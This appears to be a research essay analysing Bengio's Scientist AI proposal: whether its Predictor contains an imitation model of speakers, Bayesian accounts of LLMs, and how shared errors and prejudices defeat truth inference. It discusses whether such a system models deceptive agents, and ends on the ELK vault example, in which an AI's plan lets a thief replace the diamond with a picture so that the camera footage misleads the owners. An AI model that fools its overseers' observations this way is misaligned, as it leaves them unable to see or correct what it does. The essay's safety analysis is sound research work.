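If the Predictor gives "Our water" a probability of 0.002 as an opening and "Our water relieves" a probability of 0.0005, then "relieves" follows "Our water" with probability 0.0005 / 0.002 = 0.25. Repeating this for every possible next token gives the list of probabilities that an LLM would output, and a program can generate a brochure from such lists as it would from an LLM's.

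This wouldn't take many queries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the program could query the probability that the next token is in the first half of the list, choose a half at random according to that probability, and keep halving. Seventeen queries are enough to single out one token, so a paragraph of fifty tokens would take 850.

Bengio and colleagues describe Claim 4.9 as an engineering requirement and have not tested it. The construction also assumes that the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another. "The brochure begins: Our water" has to be at least as probable as "The brochure begins: Our water relieves", and the probabilities of all possible next tokens have to add up to one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of how far LLMs can do Bayesian inference, treats checks like these as a precondition for reading a model's outputs as posteriors. The designers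 accept that no trained Predictor will be perfectly consistent, so an imitation model recovered from one would be approximate.

The argument that the Predictor will understand natural language also depends on recovery. It starts from the fact that LLMs do, then uses Claim 4.9 to argue that a good Predictor would be about as competent. Without recovery, there would have to be another reason to expect the Predictor to know what "relieves" means.

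Bengio had conceded the main point in November 2025, in the talk on "truthification" published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. An audience member asked whether a system that can predict what agents would do is therefore capable of agency itself. Bengio answered that if you ask the system what somebody would say, you get the same thing as from an LLM, or at least from an ideal Bayesian one, but asking in factual syntax whether something is true is a different question.

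The Predictor's training target includes what con artists write, so to predict them well it has to learn how a con artist's letter is likely to continue. LawZero therefore goes too far when it says in its public, plain-language account that training never teaches the Predictor to copy the way people pursue goals, protect themselves and deceive others in what they write. LawZero may still be right about the answers the Predictor gives to questions about the world.

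### One table, two answers

The forum example shows how a single system can give both kinds of answer. As before, 200 of the 1,000 claims are true, and a guest who comes across a claim asserts it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Now two guests come across each claim and write independently.

| | Claims | First guest asserts it | Both guests assert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 200 | 180 | 162 |
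| False | 800 | 240 | 72 |
| All | 1,000 | 420 | 234 |

Once the first guest has asserted X, "X is true" gets a probability of 0.43, as before. The second guest asserts 234 of the 420 claims that the first guest asserted, so "the next speaker will assert X" gets 0.56. The second probability depends on the first, because it is the average of the rates at which the second guest asserts true claims (0.9) and false claims (0.3), weighted by the probabilities that X is true and that it is false: 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.3 ≈ 0.56.

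Now suppose that the guests praise the water nine times out of ten whether it works or not. The first guest asserts 900 of the claims, of which 180 are true, and the second guest asserts 810 of those 900. "X is true" therefore gets a probability of 0.20, and "the next speaker will assert X" gets 0.90. A system that imitated the guests would nearly always reply that the water works, but one that answered the question would be no more confident of that than before it read the first post.

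The table is a complete imitation model of guests who can only assert X or stay silent, because a program could use it to generate any number of their posts. But a table of nine numbers doesn't simulate a hotel guest in any interesting sense. The answer 0.43 doesn't imitate a guest either, because a guest would have written that the water works. Recovery alone therefore doesn't imply that the AI simulates speakers or that its answers imitate them. Simulation becomes more plausible with real texts, which are far too varied for any table.

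### Next-token predictors can be Bayesian too

LLMs can be described as Bayesian, as Scientist AI can, because a good next-token predictor also averages over explanations. Xie, Liang and colleagues argued this in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They wanted to explain in-context learning, an LLM's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. For example, if the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the 2020 model GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish".

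Their explanation is that each document in the training data has a hidden "concept" behind it, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, and that a network has to infer the concept to predict the next token well. An ideal predictor would compute

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{all concepts}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

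This is the formula for the posterior predictive, with concepts in place of theories and a piece of text in place of a statement about the world. Xie and colleagues proved that such a predictor settles on the right concept as the examples in the prompt accumulate, for artificial documents generated by a fairly simple random process. The proof requires the concepts to differ enough to outweigh the odd format of the prompt, which strings together sentences that rarely follow one another in real documents.

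More recent experiments measure how close trained networks come to the ideal. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, on artificial sequences whose exact Bayesian predictions they could calculate. One network saw only coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another saw coins with every possible bias. When both predicted 256 tosses of a 20% or 80% coin, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower. The total losses of Bayesian calculations with the same two priors differed by 2.290 bits.

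In a harder task, each symbol stood for a hidden pair of symbols, and the code changed with every sequence. Two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that didn't account for the pairs. Larger networks with more training had an extra loss of 0.040 bits per token after 1,024 tokens, compared with 0.038 for a Bayesian predictor that did. The networks also failed in the same way as the ideal Bayesian predictor. When Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols so that neither could predict them properly, the extra loss was 2.31 bits for the network and 2.30 for the Bayesian predictor.

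Large commercial models fit the Bayesian description less closely. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a test that any Bayesian has to pass when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose we tell a model how eight gout patients fared and ask about the ninth. If we instead let the model invent fifty more patients before we ask, and repeat this many times, the average answer should stay the same, because invented patients contain no new information about gout. Falck and colleagues ran tests of this kind on simple artificial data with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' predictions were stable over short invented sequences but drifted over longer ones in some settings. These models are now old, and the result may not carry over to current ones. But the test would be useful for Scientist AI, because a Predictor that failed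 it could not be giving the true posterior.

An LLM's departures from Bayes' rule are therefore a matter of degree, and a perfect LLM wouldn't have any. *TabMosaic* (2026), a paper on generating tables of data, explains that a sequence model of this kind approximates the posterior predictive for whatever target its training objective scores. An LLM's target is text, so after reading the first guest's post, a perfect LLM would give another such post a probability of 0.56. The figure of 0.43 might appear somewhere in its calculations, but its training doesn't label that figure or give users a way to ask for it. A different network might reach 0.56 just by counting how often one such post follows another, with no variable for whether the water works, and next-token training would score the two networks equally.

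Scientist AI's designers want users to be able to get the 0.43 by querying "The water relieves gout", written in factual syntax. They also want training to penalize the Predictor for giving any other figure, so they require an objective that reaches its minimum only when every answer matches the posterior. The two designs differ in which variable a user can query and which answers training rewards.

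But "every answer" includes answers about what people write. Bengio and colleagues say that using latent variables avoids optimizing the system to reproduce the distribution of human continuations, which is hard to reconcile with a training target that covers communication acts. A safer claim is that they don't intend training to reward the human continuation as an answer to a factual question.

### How much the system has to know about speakers

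To judge X from a post, the system needs only the likelihood ratio, and, as with the video-game advice, most of what makes a post hard to predict cancels out of it. Split the post into the claim c that the water relieves gout and everything else about the wording, w. The ratio then splits as well:

$$\frac{P(c, w \mid X)}{P(c, w \mid \text{not } X)} = \frac{P(c \mid X)}{P(c \mid \text{not } X)} \times \frac{P(w \mid c, X)}{P(w \mid c, \text{not } X)}$$

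If guests who make the claim word their posts the same way whether or not the water works, the last fraction is 1 and the wording doesn't affect the probability that the water works. Predicting a post takes far more information than the post provides about the water. Suppose a guest writes forty tokens about her dog, the breakfast and the water, and a good language model gives each token a probability of one in eight on average. Predicting the exact post then takes 120 bits of information. As evidence about gout, with a likelihood ratio of 3, the post provides about 1.6 bits.

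Like the classifier trained on known answers, the system may not need to represent how often guests make the claim, because assertion rates of 0.6 when X is true and 0.2 when it is false give the same ratio of 3 as rates of 0.9 and 0.3. After one post, the probability of X is 0.43 with either pair of rates, but the probability that the next guest will assert X is 0.37 with the first pair and 0.56 with the second. A system could therefore give the right probability for the gout claim without assigning one to the next post, so the critics can't show by logic alone that a speaker model must contain an imitation model.

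The ratios provide some of the information needed to predict what guests will do, because silence is evidence too. A missing post has a ratio of one half if the posting rates are 0.6 and 0.2, and one seventh if they are 0.9 and 0.3. Only rates of 0.9 and 0.3 give a ratio of 3 for a post and one seventh for silence. A system that correctly weighs both posts and silences therefore has enough information to forecast whether the next guest will post. It still can't forecast her words, because the ratios don't determine the probability of each wording when thousands are possible.

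Wording is sometimes relevant. If five posts share the same misspelling of "rheumatism", four of them are probably copies, and a sentence copied from a hotel's brochure suggests that the hotel wrote the review. To detect this, the system needs to know which wordings independent writers would be unlikely to produce. That requires a more detailed speaker model than a single ratio, but a much less detailed one than generating forum posts would require.

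A general-purpose Predictor has to model even more, because it has to answer questions about everything. The guest's exclamation marks are irrelevant to gout, but they are evidence of her mood. Her remarks about breakfast are evidence about the kitchen, and her spelling may reveal where she went to school. Almost every feature of a text is relevant to some question, so a system that has to answer any question can ignore very little of the text.

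A "sufficient statistic" is a summary that keeps everything in the data that is relevant to a given quantity. For the bias of a coin, the number of heads and the number of tosses are enough, and the order doesn't matter. Feder and Urbanke think their transformers could come so close to the Bayesian answer because part of the network collects the relevant counts and another part turns them into a forecast. The networks needed more layers and more training when the relevant summary covered the whole sequence in a complicated way. A sufficient summary for judging whether the water works might be a short list of who said it does and who copied whom, but one for predicting the next paragraph a guest will write would have to cover nearly everything the network can learn about her.

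Scientist AI is trained both to judge whether claims are true and to predict what people write. Most of its training records are communication acts, and Claim 4.9 requires the Predictor to retain the information needed to predict their wording. The Predictor contains a recoverable imitation model mainly because its designers want it to predict text as well as an LLM does, and less because it has to weigh testimony. A narrower system trained only to judge claims could do without most of that model, but the designers would then lose their argument that the Predictor will be as good with language as an LLM.

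### Whether predicting a speaker means simulating one

Having to predict the full text of a post puts strong pressure on a network to infer who is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Because they persist, inferring them makes the rest of the speaker's text easier to predict.

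Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express this as another average. If c is the conversation so far, u the next utterance and z the state of the speaker, including emotions, beliefs and goals, then

$$P(u \mid c) = \sum_{\text{all } z} P(u \mid c, z)\, P(z \mid c)$$

One way to generate an utterance from this formula is to draw a possible speaker and then draw what that speaker would say. Kang and colleagues compared LLMs trained only to predict the next token with versions of the same models also trained to follow instructions, using five collections of conversations, from Reddit threads to restaurant bookings. The models with only next-token training predicted human utterances about as well as their own. The instruction-trained versions predicted their own utterances very well and human ones much less well.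 A commercial chatbot is therefore a worse imitation model than the network its developers started from. If asked what people would say, a well-trained Predictor should resemble the original network more than the chatbot.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, go further in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that LLMs learn from next-token training to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. They compare the network to an author who has to understand the psychology of the characters in a story. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. The network continues the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To do this, it has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda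 doesn't know.

Some of the evidence comes from the networks' internal activity. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers had three openly available LLMs each play 275 roles, among them a gamer, an oracle and a jester, and calculated a direction in that activity for each role. Marks and colleagues also cite work on features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a recognizable concept. Some features are active when the network reads text in which people are being sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When researchers artificially activate one of these features in a chatbot, it shows the corresponding trait. The network evidently uses some of the same machinery to recognize a trait in others and to produce it.

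The Predictor may need such machinery even when the question is only about gout. Two assertion rates are enough for the forum guests, but suppose that the evidence for X is a long argument by a clever hotelier. The likelihood of that text if X is false depends on what a clever person would write to convince us, and estimating it well may require working out much of the hotelier's plan. Similarly, the probability that a physicist would publish a derivation if its conclusion were false depends partly on whether she would have noticed the error. Marks and colleagues point out that a network can't reliably continue the worked solution to 347 × 28 unless it can multiply. In the same way, predicting what skilled people write can require doing some of their thinking. The table of nine numbers shows that recovery doesn't imply simulation, but a network that predicts difficult texts accurately will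 probably do some simulation, even when answering a factual question.

The designers can accept this, because they distinguish representing a speaker from speaking as one. They write that the posterior "may contain latent models of malicious agents without being one." Bayes' rule gives the posterior no aims concerning its own answers, so a modelled agent's aims are just more facts to estimate. If the hotelier is a liar, an accurate posterior represents him as one and therefore gives his brochure less weight.

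Marks and colleagues draw a similar line for LLMs. They think it makes sense to talk about David's beliefs and goals, but that it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs or goals to the network that generates him. They are less sure that the simulated characters account for everything an AI assistant does. The network might be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own, or it might have goals and play the Assistant only because that serves them. In a shorter summary, *persona selection model*, Anthropic also asks whether the account will still hold for future AIs that receive longer and more intensive post-training.

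The designers' reply is convincing for the posterior as a mathematical object. The table includes guests who assert falsehoods, yet it still gives the right answer. Whether the reply holds for a trained network is an empirical question. A feature for sarcasm makes a chatbot sarcastic because the chatbot's output is text in a character's voice. In a Predictor reading "Oh yes, the water works wonders", the same feature ought to lower the probability that the water works, but the design can't guarantee that this would be its only effect. The designers suggest testing a trained Predictor with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or about someone's assertion of it.

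Like the Predictor, an LLM outputs only numbers, and a separate program draws tokens and turns them into prose, so the Predictor's numerical output doesn't help their case much. The same kind of program could turn the Predictor's numbers into a hotel brochure. LawZero's researchers have suggested a public version that accepts only factual queries, which would keep users away from the imitation model but would not remove it. The filter would also have to be quite good, because some factual queries are effectively requests for next-token predictions. For example, "The hotel's next brochure begins with the words 'Our water relieves'" is a true or false statement about the world, like a statement about tomorrow's rain, and assigning it a probability is effectively predicting the brochure's next tokens.

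## Telling a fact from an error that most speakers share

A system can keep its model of speakers separate from its answers about the world and still give wrong answers. If nearly everyone who writes about a spring says that its water relieves gout, they may be right, or they may share the same mistaken belief. The texts could be exactly the same in both cases.

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if different values of it would produce different patterns of data. When two accounts of the world give every possible text the same probability, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so the odds between them stay at their prior value however many posts the system reads.

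### Right nine times out of ten, or wrong nine times out of ten

The simplest example is a model that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. The model estimates how often clinicians make mistakes when nobody knows the right answers, using the pattern of agreement among several observers' reports on the same cases.

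In a stripped-down version, each claim is true with probability p. Several speakers independently call it "true" or "false", and each is right with probability a. The chance that k out of n speakers say "true" is

$$P(k \text{ say "true"}) = \binom{n}{k}\left[\,p\,a^{k}(1-a)^{n-k} + (1-p)\,(1-a)^{k}a^{n-k}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets covers the case where the claim is true, and the second the case where it is false. Replacing p with 1 − p and a with 1 − a swaps the two terms, so their sum stays the same.

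Suppose two speakers comment on 1,000 claims. In one world, 200 of the claims are true and each speaker is right 90% of the time. In the other, 800 are true and each speaker is right 10% of the time. In each sum below, the first number is for true claims and the second is for false ones.

| What the two speakers say | 200 true claims, speakers right 90% of the time | 800 true claims, speakers right 10% of the time |
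|---|---|---|
| Both say "true" | 162 + 8 = 170 | 8 + 162 = 170 |
| They disagree | 36 + 144 = 180 | 144 + 36 = 180 |
| Both say "false" | 2 + 648 = 650 | 648 + 2 = 650 |

The speakers agree on 820 of the 1,000 claims. Two speakers who are each independently right with probability a will agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 0.82 if a is 0.9 and also if a is 0.1. Agreement therefore shows how far the speakers are from guessing, but not whether they are usually right or usually wrong. Adding speakers doesn't help, because swapping a and 1 − a leaves the probability of agreement unchanged for any number of speakers.

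People who use such models usually assume that observers do better than chance. This is a reasonable general assumption, because a person would practically have to know the answers and state the opposite to get nine out of ten yes-or-no questions wrong.

But the swap also works on one subject at a time. If accuracy can differ between subjects, we can keep our assumptions about arithmetic and the weather, and reverse only which claims about miracle springs are true and how accurate people are about them. The texts are exactly as probable as before, and a population could plausibly be good at arithmetic and mostly wrong about springs.

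### Reversed preferences

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar tie in inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine infers what people want from what they do. They describe a person with a *reward function*, which scores how good each action is for her in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. The machine sees only the behaviour.

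Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

A preference for simple explanations does not exclude that planner, even though it looks like a cheat. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and on this measure explanations with such planners are among the simplest available. A sensible explanation also has an about equally simple twin, in which the reward function is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. If a guest walks to the spring in the rain every morning, she may want to get rid of her gout and plan well, or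 she may want to keep it and plan as badly as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the explanation we would call reasonable is probably longer than the cheats, because it has to include how strong each human bias is. For instance, it has to account for why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call this claim a conjecture. More observation wouldn't help, since their results already assume complete information about what the person would do in every situation. They conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions", which it can't get from behaviour, about what people tend to want or what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational.

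Testimony is a close parallel, in which the truth of the claims corresponds to the reward function and the speakers' accuracy corresponds to the planner. Reversing both leaves the observations unchanged. The cheating planner also has a counterpart, the theory that people write what they write regardless of the facts.

Facts have two advantages over preferences. We can sometimes check a fact without relying on a speaker, and facts constrain one another. We can reverse a reward function by adding a minus sign, but if we deny that the Earth is round, we also need new explanations for time zones, eclipses and long-haul flights. Favoring simple theories should therefore help more with facts that are connected to many others than with rewards. It helps little with an isolated claim, which we can reverse without changing anything else.

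When the question is what somebody wants, Scientist AI would face the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, with people's statements as additional behaviour to explain.

### What a few checked claims can do

A few verified records are enough to break the tie between an accuracy of 0.9 and one of 0.1. Suppose we check one claim by measurement and find that a speaker got it right. She had a 90% chance of doing so under the first account and a 10% chance under the second, so the odds go from even to 9 to 1 in favour of the first. Three correct answers out of three make the odds 729 to 1, and eighteen out of twenty make them nearly two quadrillion to one. We already know from the text that speakers are far from guessing, so the checks only have to settle whether they are usually right or usually wrong. After that, we also have a good idea which of the 980 unchecked claims are true.

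In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Bengio whether a Scientist AI could be trained with no verified claims in its data. Bengio said no, but for a different reason. He thinks verified claims mainly teach the system how to word statements about the world, so that users can later apply that wording to people and politics. He said it hardly matters for that purpose whether a particular theorem is true.

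The accuracy of the verified records matters a great deal for breaking the tie. If someone reversed every truth value in them, the system could still learn that one form of words is for claims about the world and another for claims about what people said. But it would also learn that mathematicians are nearly always wrong, and might draw conclusions about everybody else. Bengio agreed when Wiblin suggested that the system would learn from the records who tends to be truthful and apply this to new subjects.

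Bengio calls computer programs the most important source of verified records, and also mentions machine-checked proofs and scientific observations. Engineers would choose the syntax for a whole database at a time, so nobody would have to judge millions of statements individually. He is also fairly sure that a small percentage of errors would do little harm. That is right if the errors are random. If 5% of the records have the wrong truth value, a speaker who is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 86% of the time, which is still clearly far more often than not. But if a database has the same bias as the speakers, every check against it will make the biased speakers look accurate. Wiblin made this exception when he asked the question.

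### From proofs to politics

Checking people's mathematical claims shows how reliable they are about mathematics. To use that result in politics or psychology, the system has to estimate how much of that reliability carries over.

Suppose ten independent sources disagree about a political question. Seven say yes and three say no, and before hearing them we thought both answers equally probable. If each source is right with probability a, every "yes" multiplies the odds by a / (1 − a) and every "no" divides them by the same number:

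$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{7 to 3})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{7 to 3})} = \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{7-3}$$

| Assumed accuracy of each source | Odds in favour of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 130,321 to 1 | 0.99999 |
| 0.6 | about 5 to 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | about 1 to 5 | 0.16 |

A system that learns from mathematics and code that sources are right 95% of the time, and assumes the same about politics, will be practically certain that the answer to a political question is yes if ten sources say so. Someone who suspects that most people share a misconception about the question will conclude from the same ten statements that the answer is probably no.

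A good Bayesian system would soon lower its estimate of 0.95 for the sources' accuracy. Sources that accurate would split seven to three, in either direction, only about 1% of the time, while sources that are right 60% of the time would do so 26% of the time. After a few such disputes, the system could tell that political sources are much less reliable than mathematical ones. But sources that are right 40% of the time would also split this way 26% of the time, so the system couldn't distinguish 0.6 from 0.4 however many disputes it saw. If it considers the two equally probable, it should average 0.84 and 0.16 and answer 0.5. If it thinks 0.6 is nine times as probable as 0.4, it should answer 0.77.

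This is roughly how Bengio expects the system to fail, if it does. Wiblin could imagine that what it learned from the hard sciences would generalize well to psychology, or that it would fail completely there. Bengio replied that in a subject with too little information, the system would give probabilities far from 0 and 1. On serious safety questions, he would prefer this to current models' overconfidence. Bengio's answer holds for a system that gives real weight to the possibility that most speakers are wrong. But a system that has ruled this out will answer 0.84 where it should have said 0.5, and more sources will make it even more confident.

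The best remedy is some verified records from politics itself, such as election results and government accounts. Bengio and colleagues also plan to include data from medical studies and replicated experiments, which would help with parts of psychology. However, the less reliable people are, the more checks it takes to find out whether they are better or worse than chance. If they are right 90% of the time, about three checked reports are enough on average to make 90% accuracy a hundred times as probable as 10%. If they are right 60% of the time, it takes about 57 to make 60% accuracy a hundred times as probable as 40%. As with the classifier trained on known answers, checks tend to be scarcest on the subjects where people are least reliable.

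### When every speaker model is wrong

So far, the accounts that the system considers have always included the right one. When they don't, statisticians call the model *misspecified*. Bayes' rule still applies, and the posterior probabilities still add up to one, so wrong accounts receive all the probability.

Berk proved in 1966, in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, that under fairly general conditions the posterior settles on whichever accounts are closest to the real process. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

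$$D(\text{account}) = \sum_{r} q(r)\,\log\frac{q(r)}{P(r \mid \text{account})}$$

where r runs over the possible reports and q(r) is how often each one really occurs. It measures how much worse the account predicts reports, on average, than someone who knew the real frequencies. Even a small difference in this average adds up over thousands of reports.

Suppose that the spring water does nothing, but a common misconception leads 80% of people to say it relieves gout. The system considers only two accounts, both of which assume that people are right about such things 60% of the time. In the first, the water works, so 60% of people should praise it. In the second, the water does nothing, so 40% should praise it. Both figures are too low, but 60% is closer to the actual 80%.

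With even prior odds and ten people who split eight to two, the odds are 11 to 1 that the water works. With a hundred people who split eighty to twenty, they are 37 billion to 1. The water does not work, but the system grows more certain that it does as it collects more opinions, because the posterior settles on the account that comes closest to matching what people say.

We could add an account in which the water does nothing and only 20% of people are right about it. That account fits the reports perfectly, but so does one in which the water works and 80% of people are right. The system has the same tie as in the Dawid–Skene model, so its choice between the accounts depends on the prior. Better speaker models can therefore remove the false certainty, but they can't supply the missing information about the water.

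Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned of this kind of failure in inverse reinforcement learning in a 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers in that field commonly assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what is best for them and otherwise make random mistakes. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's mistakes are often systematic, and repeated mistakes distort the inference. For example, a hotel guest might mean to leave the bar at ten but stay until midnight. The machine can treat one late night as a random mistake, but after forty in a row it will be almost certain that she likes staying until midnight, even if she regrets it every morning.

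Bengio and colleagues rule out misspecification by assuming that at least one of the theories under consideration is correct. They think the assumption is reasonable because a theory can be of any length and can use ordinary language, mathematics and computer code, which covers every known scientific model. They acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if this assumption is false.

A trained system can't go through all those theories, though. When it reasons at length, it relies on small sets of statements that the Explainer proposes. The rule that puts X among the causes of "A wrote X" guarantees that these will include "the water relieves gout", but not that they will include "the guests all learned this from the same schoolbook". The designers want training to teach the Explainer which statements are most relevant, and it may well learn to propose familiar kinds of bias. But if nearly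 everyone shares an error, few texts will describe it as an error, so the Explainer will have few examples to learn from.

### One fact or many separate explanations

The designers assume, in reply, that with enough data, the theories that dominate the posterior will typically explain what people say largely by facts about the world. They call this *factual latent dominance* (Assumption 4.10 of the 2026 paper). One of their reasons is that a theory based on facts is more compact, since one fact can explain reports in many different contexts.

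Compactness can make a theory far more probable than its rival. Suppose we ask 1,000 people whether the Earth is round, and 950 say yes. A theory that treats each answer as an independent coin toss needs 1,000 bits to account for them all. A theory on which the Earth is round and people are right about it 95% of the time might take 50 bits to state, plus about 286 to specify who gave which answer, for a total of 336. Each bit saved doubles a theory's posterior probability relative to its rival, so saving 664 bits makes the second theory about 2^664 times as probable as the first. With 10,000 people, the saving would be more than ten times as large.

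However, "95% of people call the Earth round" is about equally compact, and it leaves the Earth's shape unspecified. If this survey were the only data, the fact that the Earth is round would add nothing. The fact becomes useful when the theory also has to explain what sailors write about ships disappearing over the horizon, what airlines print in their timetables, and what astronomers report about eclipses. A round Earth helps explain all of these, whereas a theory that contains only the frequencies of statements needs a new frequency for each.

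Bengio and colleagues add that facts constrain one another. It can be true that one person wrote that the Earth is flat and another wrote that it is round, but the Earth can't be both. A theory about the Earth's shape therefore has to fit everything else that depends on that shape.

The argument works well for the flat Earth, Bengio's example in his 80,000 Hours interview. If the Earth were flat, every timetable and eclipse would need a separate explanation, whereas ordinary psychology is enough to explain why a group holds false beliefs. Even if the group became much larger, the round-Earth theory would still be the better explanation, because the measurements wouldn't change.

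Wiblin pointed out that current LLMs don't usually say the Earth is flat either, so this is an easy test. Bengio agreed, except when they are playing the persona of someone who believes it. He then raised a harder case, the biases that most people share and that lead to discrimination, and said LLMs have much the same ones. He thinks Scientist AI wouldn't adopt these biases as easily, because its explanation of what people say would have to be consistent with everything else it has learned.

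### A belief that nearly everyone holds

Suppose nearly every text from some region describes the people in the next valley as dishonest. They may be dishonest, and everyone has noticed, or they may be as honest as anyone else, and children in the region learn the prejudice from their parents. Each theory explains thousands of statements by a single cause, so neither has the huge advantage that the round Earth had when the alternative was a thousand separate explanations.

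If the theory with the prejudice takes 20 more bits to state, the prior favours dishonesty by about a million to one. If both theories predict the texts equally well, more statements won't change those odds. The extra length could also be much smaller, or even negative. A theory that already includes many inherited prejudices to explain other things people say can add another with few extra bits. Either way, the answer depends on details of the prior that are unrelated to whether people in the next valley are honest.

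The prejudice is also a fact in the designers' sense, because it is a property of the people in the region and not merely something that one of them said. The system could therefore settle on the wrong fact even if Assumption 4.10 is correct.

Real texts often contain clues to whether a shared belief is true. Some people in the region trade with the next valley and know its inhabitants well. Suppose that if the inhabitants really were dishonest, 90% of these traders would say so, like everyone else. Suppose also that if the belief were only a prejudice, contact would weaken it, and only 50% of the traders would repeat it. If ten out of twenty traders repeat the accusation, the likelihood ratio is about 27,000 to 1 in favour of prejudice. Bengio is counting on this kind of coherence, which is a real advantage over repeating the majority view.

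But those percentages are assumptions about speakers. The traders may be defending people they make money from, which would make their statements much weaker evidence. If they share the general opinion, perhaps because they notice only the deals that go wrong, their statements won't differ from everyone else's. A verified record of unpaid debts would help a lot, but a record of court convictions would help less if the judges grew up in the region, since they may share that opinion.

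Nobody has tested any of this on a Predictor. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary next-token training. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small networks on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some datasets. In others, one false rule per problem type produced all the errors, much as a shared misconception would.

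Krestnikov then measured the probability the networks gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total they gave to that solution and every error the generator could have produced. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in the data would give the correct solution 50%. With random errors, networks of 86 million parameters gave it 59%. With the consistent false rule they gave it 49%, so they did not favor the truth. Networks with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. In a related test on Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov replaced names consistently, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The networks again did not favor the true version. When wrong solutions from a consistent rule outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the networks favored the false version in 90% of comparisons.

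The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. It lost slightly to the correct answer, which got 56%, and Krestnikov can't fully explain why. Complicated errors also did no worse than simple ones. When Krestnikov made a false rule longer by having it store up to 64 constants, the share of the correct solution didn't rise. This gives some reason to doubt that training finds the most compact theory by itself.

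These networks had no verified records and no way to answer a question about truth, and Scientist AI's training objective, unlike theirs, is supposed to favour short theories explicitly. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the full design would work. Their results fit the Dawid–Skene analysis, in which disagreement partly reveals independent errors but not a consistent one.

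To test Assumption 4.10 in a working system, Bengio and colleagues suggest inspecting the Explainer's proposals and checking that the Predictor's answers about a claim and about people's assertions of it are consistent across contexts. These tests should expose a system that explains statements only by other statements. They are less likely to expose a shared bias, because a system's answers about the next valley can be consistent and still wrong.

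A harder test would use an error that people have since corrected. Before the 1980s, for instance, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and few suspected the bacterium that causes most of them. One could train a Predictor only on data from before that time and check what probability it assigns to the claim that bacteria cause ulcers. A probability of 0.2 would be much more useful than 0.0001 because it would leave a doctor some reason to investigate, though 0.95 would be too much to expect.

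## Whether "X is true" comes to mean "people would call X true"

So far we have assumed that when the Predictor gives a probability for "The water relieves gout" in factual syntax, it is the probability that the water relieves gout. But since most of the training data are people's statements, it might instead be the probability that people would call the claim true. This failure would differ from being misled by a shared error, because the system might have all the evidence it needs, and even work out the truth, and still report how likely people are to agree with the claim.

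In most statistical models, the data give a variable its meaning. If a column contains temperatures, the variable is temperature, whatever the column is called. A latent variable has no column of data to define it. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explains that Scientist AI uses a piece of text to specify what each variable represents, whether or not anyone has observed that variable. He expects the network to generalize from the statements it has seen to new ones, much as LLMs handle new sentences.

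However, a latent variable's name does not guarantee what the variable represents. Suppose a model has one latent variable for whether the water works and another for whether people believe it works. Swapping the two names would not change the model's predictions of any brochure or forum post, so something in the training has to attach the right name to each variable.

### The diamond and the camera

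Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has inferred about things its users cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, and the vault's owners watch through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. The system then searches for plans whose forecast footage looks good to people.

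Some of these plans keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage looks just as good. The owners see only a diamond, but the predictor must somehow have taken the picture into account to forecast the footage correctly.

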